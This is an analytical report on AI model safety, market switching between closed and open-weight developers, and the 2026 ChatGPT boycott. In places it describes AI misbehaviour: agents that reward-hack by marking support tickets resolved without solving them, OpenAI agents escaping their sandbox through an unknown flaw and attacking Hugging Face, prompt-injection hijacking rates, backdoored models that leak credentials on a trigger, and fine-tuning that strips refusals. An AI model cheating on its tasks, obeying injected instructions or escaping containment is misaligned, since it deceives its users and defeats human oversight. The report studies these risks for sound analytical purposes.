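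Gray Swan's newer results show a much wider gap than CAISI's test of GLM-5.2. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that at least one of 15 attacks succeeded in 2.3% of cases for the closed Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

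If each attack had the same, independent chance of success, an attacker would need to send the support firm about 450 malicious emails for an even chance of hijacking Gemini 4 Argon, 10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 4 for Nemotron. These figures are rough because real attacks aren't independent, since a model that resists one trick tends to resist similar ones. But a firm that receives email from the public can expect to get ten malicious messages.

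Gray Swan developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, yet Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection (another name for this kind of attack). This is some reason to believe Gray Swan's claim that it controls its own findings.

The firm also needs a model that does the work it claims to have done. Gray Swan measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score without completing its task, for example by marking a support ticket as resolved without solving the problem. The seven best models were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but so were two closed models, Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

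A firm leaving Anthropic for a closed rival could therefore end up with a model that cheats in more than half of such tests. Brand is an unreliable guide to safety, since one Google model was the hardest to hijack and another cheated the most.

A firm that downloads a model also has to worry about the file itself. Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance on this in 2026, even though both had signed the letter in favour of open weights. Their advice, summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), is to confirm with a cryptographic signature that the file matches the one the developer published, and to do this before testing how the model behaves. If the developer didn't sign it, the company should record the file's integrity as an open risk.

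Testing alone may not catch a tampered model. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the model leaked a project's credentials when given a particular trigger. They warned that almost nothing companies run today would detect this. Separately, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Both were research demonstrations, so they don't show how common tampered copies are.

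Self-hosting also has a security advantage, because the firm's data stays on machines it controls. A firm that handles medical records might reasonably accept a model that is somewhat easier to hijack in return for that control, provided it limits what the model can open or send.

The firm bears most of this difference. It pays for the filters, signature checks and engineers that a closed developer would otherwise supply, and it is responsible when these protections fail. Its customers bear the rest if their records leak. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, argues that a company hosting an open-weight model itself wants to know that the model has "reasonable alignment built in". This matters most to a small firm without a security team.

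### Developer conduct

A customer who left because its supplier skipped a safety test will want to know whether the new developer runs such tests at all. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest attempt to compare developers on this. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

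| Developer | Open-weight models | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | None | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Gemma | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | Llama, Muse Glimmer | D+ | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | GLM | D- | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen | D- | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | Some older Grok models | F | D- | D | F |
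| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The companies that mainly sell closed models take the top three places, but xAI fails. On current harms, a category that includes performance on safety benchmarks, Z.ai and Alibaba are only one step below OpenAI. The gap is much larger in risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests and outside review and is the category closest to the support firm's complaint. The developers of GLM, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral all fail it.

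Those four companies also had no published safety framework when the institute collected its evidence. The reviewers thought the ratings of the three Chinese companies largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own efforts. According to The Next Web, Stanford's Graham Webster thinks China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. Complying with them may therefore do little about the risks a safety framework covers.

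The grades reflect more than conduct. One indicator is how well a company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning, which a developer that publishes weights can hardly do. Low grades may also partly reflect missing information. Five companies, including Z.ai, answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't.

High grades call for similar caution. A grade that depends heavily on published documents will favour companies that write good ones, and the institute calls stated commitments an unreliable guide to what companies do. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause.

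Z.ai has also changed since June. When it released GLM-5.2 that month, it reported no results of its own for cyber capabilities, hijacking or safeguards, according to CAISI. Two months later, it published GLM-5.3's scores on two cyber benchmarks. Those scores, the delayed release of the weights and the framework it wrote with Concordia AI might well earn Z.ai a higher grade in a new edition of the Index.

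Moonshot, which isn't among the nine companies, gave outsiders less time. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. To fix the safeguards before release, the company would have had to do it over a weekend or miss that deadline.

OpenAI's schedule for GPT-6.2 Astra was less rushed. SecureBio got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and received updated versions on 6 November. OpenAI launched the model on 17 November. The tests found a weakness, and OpenAI fixed it before any customer used the model.

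### Western open-weight models

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). There is only patchy evidence that Western models are safer, though a firm that distrusts Chinese developers might expect them to be.

gpt-oss is the best case, because OpenAI deliberately tried to make it dangerous before publishing it and reported the results. But it is an older model. In CAISI's November 2025 comparison, it solved 43% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking solved 56% and OpenAI's closed GPT-5 solved 63%. It might still be good enough for tasks like sorting support tickets.

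Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL is newer and did worst in both the hijacking test and the November contest. Mistral, the leading European developer, has the lowest grade in the Index. The reviewers criticised its weak results on safety benchmarks and said its leaders play down, and sometimes dismiss, the risks of frontier AI.

Meta's overall grade of D+ is below those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind but above those of Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral. Hedlin notes that Meta's Muse Glimmer is small enough to run on a personal device, so a firm could use it without sending data to anyone. But the grade is for the company, so it doesn't show how easily someone could hijack that model.

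Hedlin wants the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Nemotron's results suggest that an American developer isn't enough to make a model safe. Open models vary so much that a firm can infer little about a model's safety from its country of origin, and not much more from its weights being public.

### Containment failures and the value of being behind

The Index stopped collecting evidence five weeks before OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face. If the reviewers had known about the attack, they might have given OpenAI failing grades in governance and in existential safety, the category that covers internal monitoring and control. Assuming the Index's six categories count about equally, those grades would have lowered OpenAI's score from 2.28 to about 1.7, still above Z.ai's 0.88.

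A customer could reasonably object that this arithmetic misses the point. OpenAI had one of the better safety frameworks in the industry and still lost control of its agents, after its own staff had seen warning signs. Someone who cares about what developers do might give that failure more weight than all the documents combined.

It is harder to say whether open-weight developers contain their models any better. The reviewers credited Z.ai with some precautions for models it uses internally. But Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all got a D or worse for information sharing, so if one of them had a similar accident, outsiders might never hear about it.

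A company whose models are only as capable as Kimi K3 is probably less likely to suffer an escape like OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in the software around them, while Kimi K3 couldn't run code of its choice in any of 41 exploit tasks, even when CAISI told it where the flaw was. The lag between public releases may understate the difference in capability, because the leading laboratories also run unreleased models like the one behind most of the July attack.

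The protection is temporary, however. UK AISI estimates that open-weight developers match the cyber capabilities of the best closed models within months. They will then need containment like the kind OpenAI has built since July. OpenAI says it now trains its frontier models without live internet access, isolates them behind several barriers, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. But OpenAI was also confident in its earlier sandbox. A developer that reaches the same capabilities without comparable precautions could repeat the July accident and then publish the model that caused it.

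A customer who objects to a supplier building systems it can't contain has a fair reason, for now, to prefer a developer whose models are some months behind. That reason weakens as the gap closes, and the customer would have to check whether the new supplier's precautions improve along with its models.

Careless conduct mainly harms the public. In July it harmed Hugging Face, not OpenAI's customers. If Z.ai or Moonshot had a similar accident, the support firm would probably learn about it from the news.

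## Where customers go when they leave, and why

The argument that leaving over safety defeats itself depends on departing customers moving to open-weight models. In the worked example, the argument failed when customers could move to a slightly safer closed rival instead, and the real departures of 2026 look more like that case. People who left a closed developer on principle mostly seem to have chosen another closed developer. Companies did move a lot of work to open-weight models, but they mainly cited cost and control of their own data.

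### The ChatGPT boycott

The largest departure on principle was the boycott of ChatGPT in February and March 2026, which began as a political protest. A campaign called QuitGPT objected to $25 million in political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to US immigration authorities' use of a ChatGPT-based tool to screen résumés, according to The News' *ChatGPT or 'QuitGPT'?* (2026). About 700,000 people had reportedly signed up before the events that made the campaign famous, according to Mint's opinion piece *AI market rivalry is intensifying to threaten software services* (2026).

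Anthropic had a contract with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that President Trump then ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, and the defense secretary announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement to run its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal had the same red lines that Anthropic had demanded, but many users didn't believe him.

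The Pentagon also dropped a supplier over safety, but because it was too restrictive, and had a replacement the same day. This matches what the third view predicts for cautious developers, except that the replacement was a closed model.

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on consumers, using data from the analytics company Sensor Tower. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before on Saturday 28 February, compared with an average daily change of 9% over the previous 30 days. From 28 February to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous 30 days.

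Lee gives only percentages, so readers can't tell how many people they represent. ChatGPT's daily users in the US fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday. Much of that was probably the usual weekend dip, because the number was only 2% lower than the week before.

Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday 27 February and 51% on Saturday, doubling in two days. ChatGPT's downloads were still rising on the Friday, by 14%, so some of Claude's new users were probably responding to Anthropic's refusal or to the publicity, and hadn't left OpenAI. Claude's daily US downloads passed ChatGPT's for the first time on 2 March, by Sensor Tower's count, although ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large.

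The campaign's own totals are much harder to use. QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million people in early March, but FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) explains that this included anyone who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott. Someone who shared the news but kept using ChatGPT counted as much as a subscriber who left. The campaign later raised its figure to four million, based on website signatures, social media shares and "credible app usage data", according to Caswell's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

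QuitGPT pointed people towards Confer, Alpine and Lumo, which it described as more private and open-source, alongside Gemini and Claude, and advised strongly against Grok (Euronews, 2026). But users posted guides for moving to Claude, and Claude went to the top of the app charts. App data doesn't include people who download weights and run them at home, so some people may have left for open models without being counted. There were probably few of them, because most people who use a chatbot on their phone don't run their own.

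### What kind of departure it was

The users who left OpenAI in February objected to the military use of AI. The company hadn't broken its safety framework. The closest it came to breaking a promise was when Altman signed the deal that Anthropic had refused, shortly after publicly supporting Anthropic's position.

These customers were protesting the developer's conduct, not weak refusals, so an open-weight model would have suited many of them well. They chose Claude when its developer had just given up a contract worth up to $200 million over the same issue, which made the two companies unusually easy to compare.

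OpenAI changed the contract within days. Altman conceded that the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy", Singh (2026) reports in *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 295% after Pentagon deal; Claude tops US charts*. He also wrote that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed to announce it on the Friday, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. The company said the amended terms would rule out using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. BGR's *Why Are People Getting Rid Of ChatGPT* (2026) adds that this covers surveillance through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", and that OpenAI said intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, wouldn't use its services.

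This is better evidence than any of the cases of loosened filters that customers can make a developer more cautious. But people were complaining as well as leaving, and OpenAI may have reacted more to the complaints than to the uninstalls. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that one-star reviews of ChatGPT rose 775% on the Saturday and that a Reddit post calling on people to delete the app got 30,000 upvotes. OpenAI also conceded little, since Altman had said from the start that the deal prohibited domestic mass surveillance, and the company kept the contract.

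### How long the boycott lasted

ChatGPT uninstalls stayed high for at least two months. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) cites Sensor Tower figures showing that uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier, and 132% higher in April. These comparisons overstate the effect because ChatGPT had more users in 2026 than in 2025.

According to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), Claude's share of US chatbot app use rose from 1.5% in January to 13.1% in April, so at least some of its gain lasted beyond the news coverage. ChatGPT's share fell from 45.3% to 38.1% over the same period, while Google's Gemini stayed at roughly 25%.

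The boycott can't explain all of Claude's gains. Claude rose from 124th in Apple's US App Store on 28 January to 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, and stayed in the top ten after they aired. Most of that climb came before OpenAI's deal was public. Claude also gained more share than ChatGPT lost, so some of its gain must have come from other apps.

By June, ChatGPT had passed a billion monthly app users, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). In the same month, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) described consumers increasingly choosing Gemini. Hale's figure is higher than Apptopia's, so the two must be measuring different things. ChatGPT was gaining users while losing market share. Gemini is also a closed model, so this shift, whatever caused it, didn't lead to open weights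 either.

Consumers can easily leave a chatbot and come back, so leaving is a weak punishment for the developer. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports a late 2025 survey of 388 people (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026). Of the 170 active users with complete answers, 82.4% used at least two chat platforms. Someone who already has Claude on their phone can stop using ChatGPT in a minute and start again just as quickly.

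The sample came from technology forums and professional networks, so ordinary users probably try fewer products. But about as many respondents had used DeepSeek, an open-weight developer's app, as had used Claude (24.5% and 24.9%). The survey took place a few months before the boycott sent Claude to the top of the charts. Content filtering and made-up answers were among respondents' most common frustrations. This supports the third view's claim that filters annoy people, but it doesn't show whether people switch because of them.

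A boycott can most easily recruit the people who use the product least. Apptopia found that high-frequency users of AI apps almost never stop, while half of low-frequency users drop off each month. About a quarter of those who have dropped off return to some AI app each month. A casual user who deleted ChatGPT in March might have stopped using it in April anyway.

### What the boycott might have cost OpenAI

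*How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) imagines 10 million people leaving, several times what the campaign claimed. If 5% of them had been paying, OpenAI would have lost 500,000 subscriptions, or about $10 million a month. Over a year, that would have been about 0.4% of the roughly $30 billion in revenue the company was aiming for in 2026.

Under the rule derived from Klein and Leffler, a loss of that size is almost no deterrent. It raises the gain needed to tempt the developer in the earlier example from $10 million to $10.8 million.

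Attributing the whole fall in ChatGPT's share of US app use to the boycott gives a much higher estimate. That share fell from 45.3% to 38.1%, a loss of about 16%. If revenue fell in the same proportion and never recovered, the developer would have to gain about $42 million from breaking its promise to make up for the loss. The real effect was probably much closer to the first estimate, since paying users are less likely to leave and Claude was growing anyway.

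Both figures come from a boycott that had a famous target, a popular alternative and a great deal of press coverage. A boycott over a skipped safety test would be unlikely to have any of these.

### Companies that left over price

Lindy, a San Francisco startup that makes AI assistants for email and calendars, is the clearest example of a company leaving a closed developer completely. NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* reports that Lindy was spending more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll of more than two dozen people. In June 2026 it moved all its traffic to DeepSeek V4. Its founder, Flo Crivello, said DeepSeek was ten times cheaper and called the move "a very, very simple business decision".

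Larger companies have mostly moved only part of their work to open-weight models. Exame (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that the delivery company DoorDash gives simpler tasks to Kimi K2.6 and keeps Anthropic's Fable for the hardest ones. DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang said the combination performed much better and cost less than an earlier set-up that used only Anthropic's frontier models. Siemens uses DeepSeek and Z.ai models alongside those from Mistral and American developers, including Nvidia.

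The biggest case is AT&T. 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), which also relays Financial Times reporting, says the telecoms company runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and aims for 70% within a year. AT&T processes around 45 billion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text by which suppliers measure and bill use). It also trains open models further on its own data, and on some tasks they then match or beat closed ones. Such training can weaken a model's refusals, so a company that leaves a closed developer to save money may end up with weaker safeguards than the open model had when it was downloaded.

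In January, the dating app Tinder expected to spend about $1 million on AI in 2026. By July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year, and it has started sending some of its users' requests to open-weight models.

None of these companies said it was leaving over safety. Digital Realty, a data centre operator, came closest. Its staff use an internal chat system built on open weights, and Scott Wallace, a senior director, gave data sovereignty and security as reasons. He said customer data doesn't go to outside frontier models. That is a concern about product safety, but it applies to any supplier that holds the company's data, however well that supplier keeps its promises.

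Some companies considered the savings from open models but stayed with closed developers. Jon Gordner runs Comment.io, a startup building a document editor for programmers and AI agents. He told NPR that a cheaper model isn't worth it if his team has to spend two or three weeks fixing its mistakes. He also said that Anthropic and OpenAI were selling subscriptions at a large discount to attract customers, and that he would start evaluating open models when the discounts ended.

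### How big the savings are

Open models aren't always cheap. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares prices at two points. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. In July 2026, Kimi K3 cost half as much per output token as GPT-5.6 Sol.

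A model with a lower token price can still cost more to use, because some models need many more tokens to reach an answer. The last column below gives the total cost of running each model through the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a standard set of tests.

| Model | Weights | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
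| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

A firm that moves from GPT-5.6 Sol to Kimi K3 saves 29% on these tests, but Kimi K3 runs at half the speed. To save 80% or more, the firm has to accept a weaker model, and the cheapest in the table, Grok 4.5, is closed. It is also one of the models whose safeguards Far.ai broke cheaply. A customer who shops only on price can therefore lose safeguards without switching to an open-weight model.

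### How much work has moved

The most quoted figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers reach hundreds of models through one connection. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed 100 trillion tokens of its traffic in *State of AI*. At the end of 2024, Chinese open-weight models had as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens. Over the following year they averaged 13% and in some weeks came close to 30%. All open-weight models had reached about a third of tokens by late 2025. Use of open-weight models jumped when developers released strong new ones and stayed up afterwards, which suggests people were doing real work with them.

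The figures for American companies rose later and faster. 凤凰网's *扛不住了，从4.5%到46%，美企正在悄悄倒向中国AI* (2026), citing a CNBC report of 7 July, puts Chinese models' share of the tokens US companies bought through OpenRouter at 4.5% in the first half of 2025. The share has been above 30% every week since 8 February 2026, with a peak of 46%.

The timing doesn't fit a departure over safety. The share had already passed 30% almost three weeks before OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Axios noted that the most used model on OpenRouter in February came from the Chinese company MiniMax, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked fifth. Developers had already been moving to open weights for months to save money when consumers began leaving one closed AI company for another on principle.

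OpenRouter's customers aren't typical companies. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) estimates that the service handles about 2% of the world's tokens and probably overrepresents developers and sophisticated users. The average account uses more than five models, and 70% of accounts use at least two providers. People sign up to OpenRouter because they want to switch between models, so its traffic will show a lot of switching, and it won't include customers such as a bank that buys Claude through a large contract.

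Chinese open models' share of tokens also overstates their share of spending. OpenRouter's analysts told CNBC that these models cost 60% to 90% less than Anthropic's and OpenAI's. If 46% of tokens go to models that are 60% cheaper than the rest, those models receive about 25% of spending. If they are 90% cheaper, they receive about 8%. The developer that lost the customer still loses everything the customer used to spend with it.

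Vercel, which hosts software for developers, runs a similar service. Open-weight models handled 7% of its tokens in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026, according to 机器之心.

Most large companies are much further behind, so AT&T is an exception for now. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, Kulp (2026) found in August that open-weight models were "far from the norm" at large companies, outside some niches such as heavily regulated industries. Scott Likens, chief AI engineer at the consultancy PwC, said the models were one of his clients' top three topics but that he hadn't seen them used at scale. Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, which tracks company spending, called growth in spending on open-weight models "marginal but meaningful".

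Part of the reason is that leaving takes more work for a large company. It has to choose a model and a host, test the model thoroughly and check the downloaded file for malware. Taboga points out that customers often buy much more than a model. A closed developer may bundle the model with other software or guarantee its service in a contract, and the customer's staff may already be trained on its tools. A free download doesn't replace any of these.

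### What partial exit leaves behind

Closed developers don't necessarily lose business when open models gain share. If AT&T's percentages refer to tokens, it now sends closed models 60% of its 45 billion tokens a day, or 27 billion. If its total use doubles over the next year and it reaches its target of 70% for open models, closed models will get 30% of 90 billion, which is also 27 billion. Taboga notes that use of closed models kept growing in the eighteen months after DeepSeek R1, even as use of open-weight models rose sharply.

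These partial moves strengthen the threat to leave over safety in one way and weaken it in another. DoorDash has already paid to connect Kimi and learn how to use it, so it could move more work cheaply if Anthropic broke a promise. But it has already moved the easy tasks, and it still buys from Anthropic the work that Kimi does worst. In the terms of the worked example, its switching cost is lower, but it would give up more usefulness on each remaining task.

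Ticket sorting is the obvious work for the support firm to move to a cheap model, and a firm that watches its costs will move it whether or not its supplier skips a safety test. Once the work has moved, the firm can't withdraw it to punish the supplier for skipping a test.

A firm can also split its work between two closed suppliers. Smartsheet, which makes work-management software, told Kulp that it mostly uses Anthropic's and Amazon's models and is exploring open ones to protect itself against price changes. If it became dissatisfied with Anthropic, it might find it easiest to move its difficult work to Amazon, which it already uses.

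### When Anthropic switched off Fable 5

Customers can also lose a model without deciding to leave. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide on 12 June 2026, three days after it went on sale, in response to a US government order over the Amazon researchers' findings.

There seems to be no public count of where its users went. Switching was probably easy for most of them, because few companies could have built much around a model in three days. A customer who had been using Claude Opus 4.8 the week before could presumably go back to it, at half the price per token.

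Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, while Fable 5 was unavailable. In its first week, the number of customers using it through Vercel grew about 80-fold. Their daily token volume grew about 27-fold, so the average customer was using about a third as much as at the start, which suggests that many were trying it out. The head of the team at Vercel told CNBC that price had played a part. Lindy also left Anthropic in June, but because of its bills.

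People may have tried GLM-5.2 the week it came out because it was cheap and new, as they had with earlier releases. That explains these facts at least as well as customers leaving Fable 5 does. By mid-July, Fable 5 was back on sale and DoorDash was using it for its most complex work.

The shutdown gives customers a reason to keep an open-weight model available regardless of the developer's conduct, because an order to a developer can't switch off a copy on the customer's own machines. Some people already disliked depending on one company. In *Claude Code used to be the obvious choice*, Belshaw describes paying $100 a month for Claude until Opus 4.7 disappointed him. The convenience then no longer outweighed his discomfort about relying so heavily on one American platform, and he tried Google's open-weight Gemma on his own computer. He is one developer, and he might have stayed if the new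 model had been better.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

July's attack on Hugging Face was a better test of customers' willingness to leave over safety than the boycott. If customers punish careless conduct, some should have left OpenAI afterward.

There is little public evidence that customers left OpenAI over the attack. No public figures comparable to Sensor Tower's from February cover the weeks after it, and no large buyer is known to have dropped OpenAI and given the attack as its reason. Companies did discuss open-weight or open-source models more often. In August and September, mentions of them on US companies' earnings calls and at investor meetings were about six times as frequent as a year earlier, according to 机器之心, which cites the research firm AlphaSense. But the companies it quotes talk about cost and control of data rather than safety.

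The executives Kulp interviewed in August gave similar reasons. Fitz Nowlan of SmartBear, a software company, wanted lower costs and faster responses. He also saw open models as a way to avoid the risk that a closed developer would launch a product competing with his own, which is a concern about the supplier's behavior but not about safety.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the same month as the attack, which makes any movement of customers in July hard to interpret. Taboga recounts that demand was so high that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers. Some of that demand might have come from people leaving OpenAI in disgust, but Kimi K3 had just ranked third on a widely followed index of model performance, which is enough to explain it. A customer who wanted to switch to Moonshot's own service that week could have been turned away.

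Growth figures can't show whether any customers left. Anthropic grew 45% in the third quarter, which covers the attack and its aftermath, but it could have lost customers over the same period while gaining some from OpenAI. Google's figures would have the same problem, and they would also be harder to interpret because many people get Gemini with products they use for other purposes.

Companies may also have left without saying why. NPR found that, because of the politics, many are reluctant to advertise that they use Chinese models. A buyer with a yearly contract may wait until it ends to leave, and one that moved a tenth of its requests in August would have had no reason to announce it. So customers' silence is only weak evidence that they didn't mind.

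The July reaction contrasts sharply with the one in February, which showed up in a day. In an article that Alberto quotes, Rutger Bregman, a historian and early promoter of QuitGPT, argued that boycotts succeed when they have a clear target and people have plenty of good alternatives. In February, two companies had taken opposite sides of a question that anyone could understand, and a user could move from one to the other in minutes. In July, the victim was a company that most ChatGPT users had probably never heard of, ChatGPT worked as it had the day before, and no competitor had just given up a large contract to avoid the same mistake.

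## What could make the alternative safer or take it away

Developers and hosts can make open-weight models safer, which gives customers who leave a closed developer over safety a better alternative. Governments can make the models harder to get.

Suppose the open model in the worked example improves from 0.4 to 0.65 on safety and nothing else changes. The safety gap before the breach is then 0.25, so customers with *t* below 120, who make up 60% of the market, already use the open model. The breach narrows the gap to 0.05, so the savings outweigh the lost safety for everyone and the remaining 40% leave.

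At the same profit per customer, the developer's annual profit would fall from $10 million with 70% of the market to $5.7 million with 40%. But it would now lose all of that profit by cheating, so a year of cheating would have to bring in $120 million to tempt it, up from $67 million when the open model was at 0.4. A safer open model therefore strengthens the threat to leave, even though it takes much of the developer's market.

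### Classifiers that hosts and customers add

The quickest way to make an open-weight model safer is to check its inputs and outputs with a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that judges whether text breaks a rule. The firm's software sends each incoming message to the classifier, which returns a label or a score. If the score is above a threshold the firm has chosen, the software blocks the message or passes it to a person. Otherwise the main model drafts an answer, and the classifier checks the draft before the user sees it. This second check can catch a harmful answer to a question that looked harmless.

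Mistral's Shieldstral is a recent example. The Next Web describes it as a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, also takes a written policy and reasons about whether text breaks it. The support firm could write a rule against giving self-harm instructions and change it the same day without retraining the model.

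Mistral claims Shieldstral matches models seven times its size, but the support firm can't tell from that how many jailbreaks would still get through. Using two checks would also stop more harmless text than using one. If each check wrongly stops 1% of harmless text, and the mistakes are independent, a firm with 10,000 tickets a day would hold up about 200 of them.

A firm that runs its own classifier can at least set the threshold for what it blocks. Hugging Face's investigators could have configured one to allow attack logs, which they couldn't do with the closed models that refused their requests.

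None of this restrains a criminal, who can run the main model without the classifier. But the threat to leave depends on whether an honest customer can make the open model safe enough for its own use. In the earlier calculation, a filter that cost 10 and raised the open model to 0.6 made every customer willing to leave after the breach. Small firms are the least likely to build such a filter, so a host that ran a good classifier by default would probably do more for their bargaining power than a better classifier they had to install.

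### Safeguards in the weights themselves

Fine-tuning can undo refusals cheaply because training a model to refuse doesn't remove the underlying knowledge. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used successive filters to remove text related to biological threats from the training data of several 6.9-billion-parameter models, which they trained from scratch. They then attacked the finished models by training them further on the missing material.

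The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, had mostly failed within a few dozen steps. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool, so filtering does little against an attacker who already has the right documents. GLM-5.2 is about a hundred times larger than these models, and a larger model might work out more of what the filter removed.

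Filters also miss some dangerous text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to reduce the effect of those mistakes. The model trains on everything, but text labelled as dangerous can change only a reserved set of parameters, which the researchers then delete. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, the method removed knowledge of biology. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as reversing an older method of making a model forget.

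Modular training tries to keep a dangerous capability in a part of the model that the developer can remove. The developer could then publish the weights without that part and keep the full model for customers it has vetted. In his July post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei describes recent work on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as a promising way to make open weights safer, but he gives no results.

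Further training removes refusals much more easily than it restores missing knowledge, but an attacker with enough data and patience can do both. Critics say machine unlearning and tamper-resistant designs either damage useful abilities or don't last, according to Özcan and colleagues, who think it's too early to dismiss these methods. Cyber skills are probably the hardest to remove, because writing an exploit draws on the same knowledge as fixing a bug, and many customers are paying for a model that can fix bugs.

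Biology may be a better place to start. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while building a defence would take years.

OpenAI already filtered some hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data. Such filtering could make leaving a closed developer easier for a customer that doesn't want to support a dangerous product, and it would weaken the case for banning open weights, but it won't make the support firm's chatbot harder to hijack.

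### Testing before release

Amodei prefers mandatory tests to a ban. The tests would check models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, and less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He says the rule would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it would benefit too.

A published test result would make it much easier for the support firm to compare an open model with its current one. A compulsory test would help the firm more directly, because a developer that skipped it would be breaking the law, and the firm wouldn't have to leave to punish the developer.

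Testing open and closed models the same way is hard. A regulator can test a closed model with its classifiers on, because that is how customers will use it, but it has to test open weights with the safeguards removed, because somebody will remove them. The same underlying model could therefore pass as a closed product but fail if its weights were released. That may be the right result, but customers would then have to choose between the latest closed models and older open ones.

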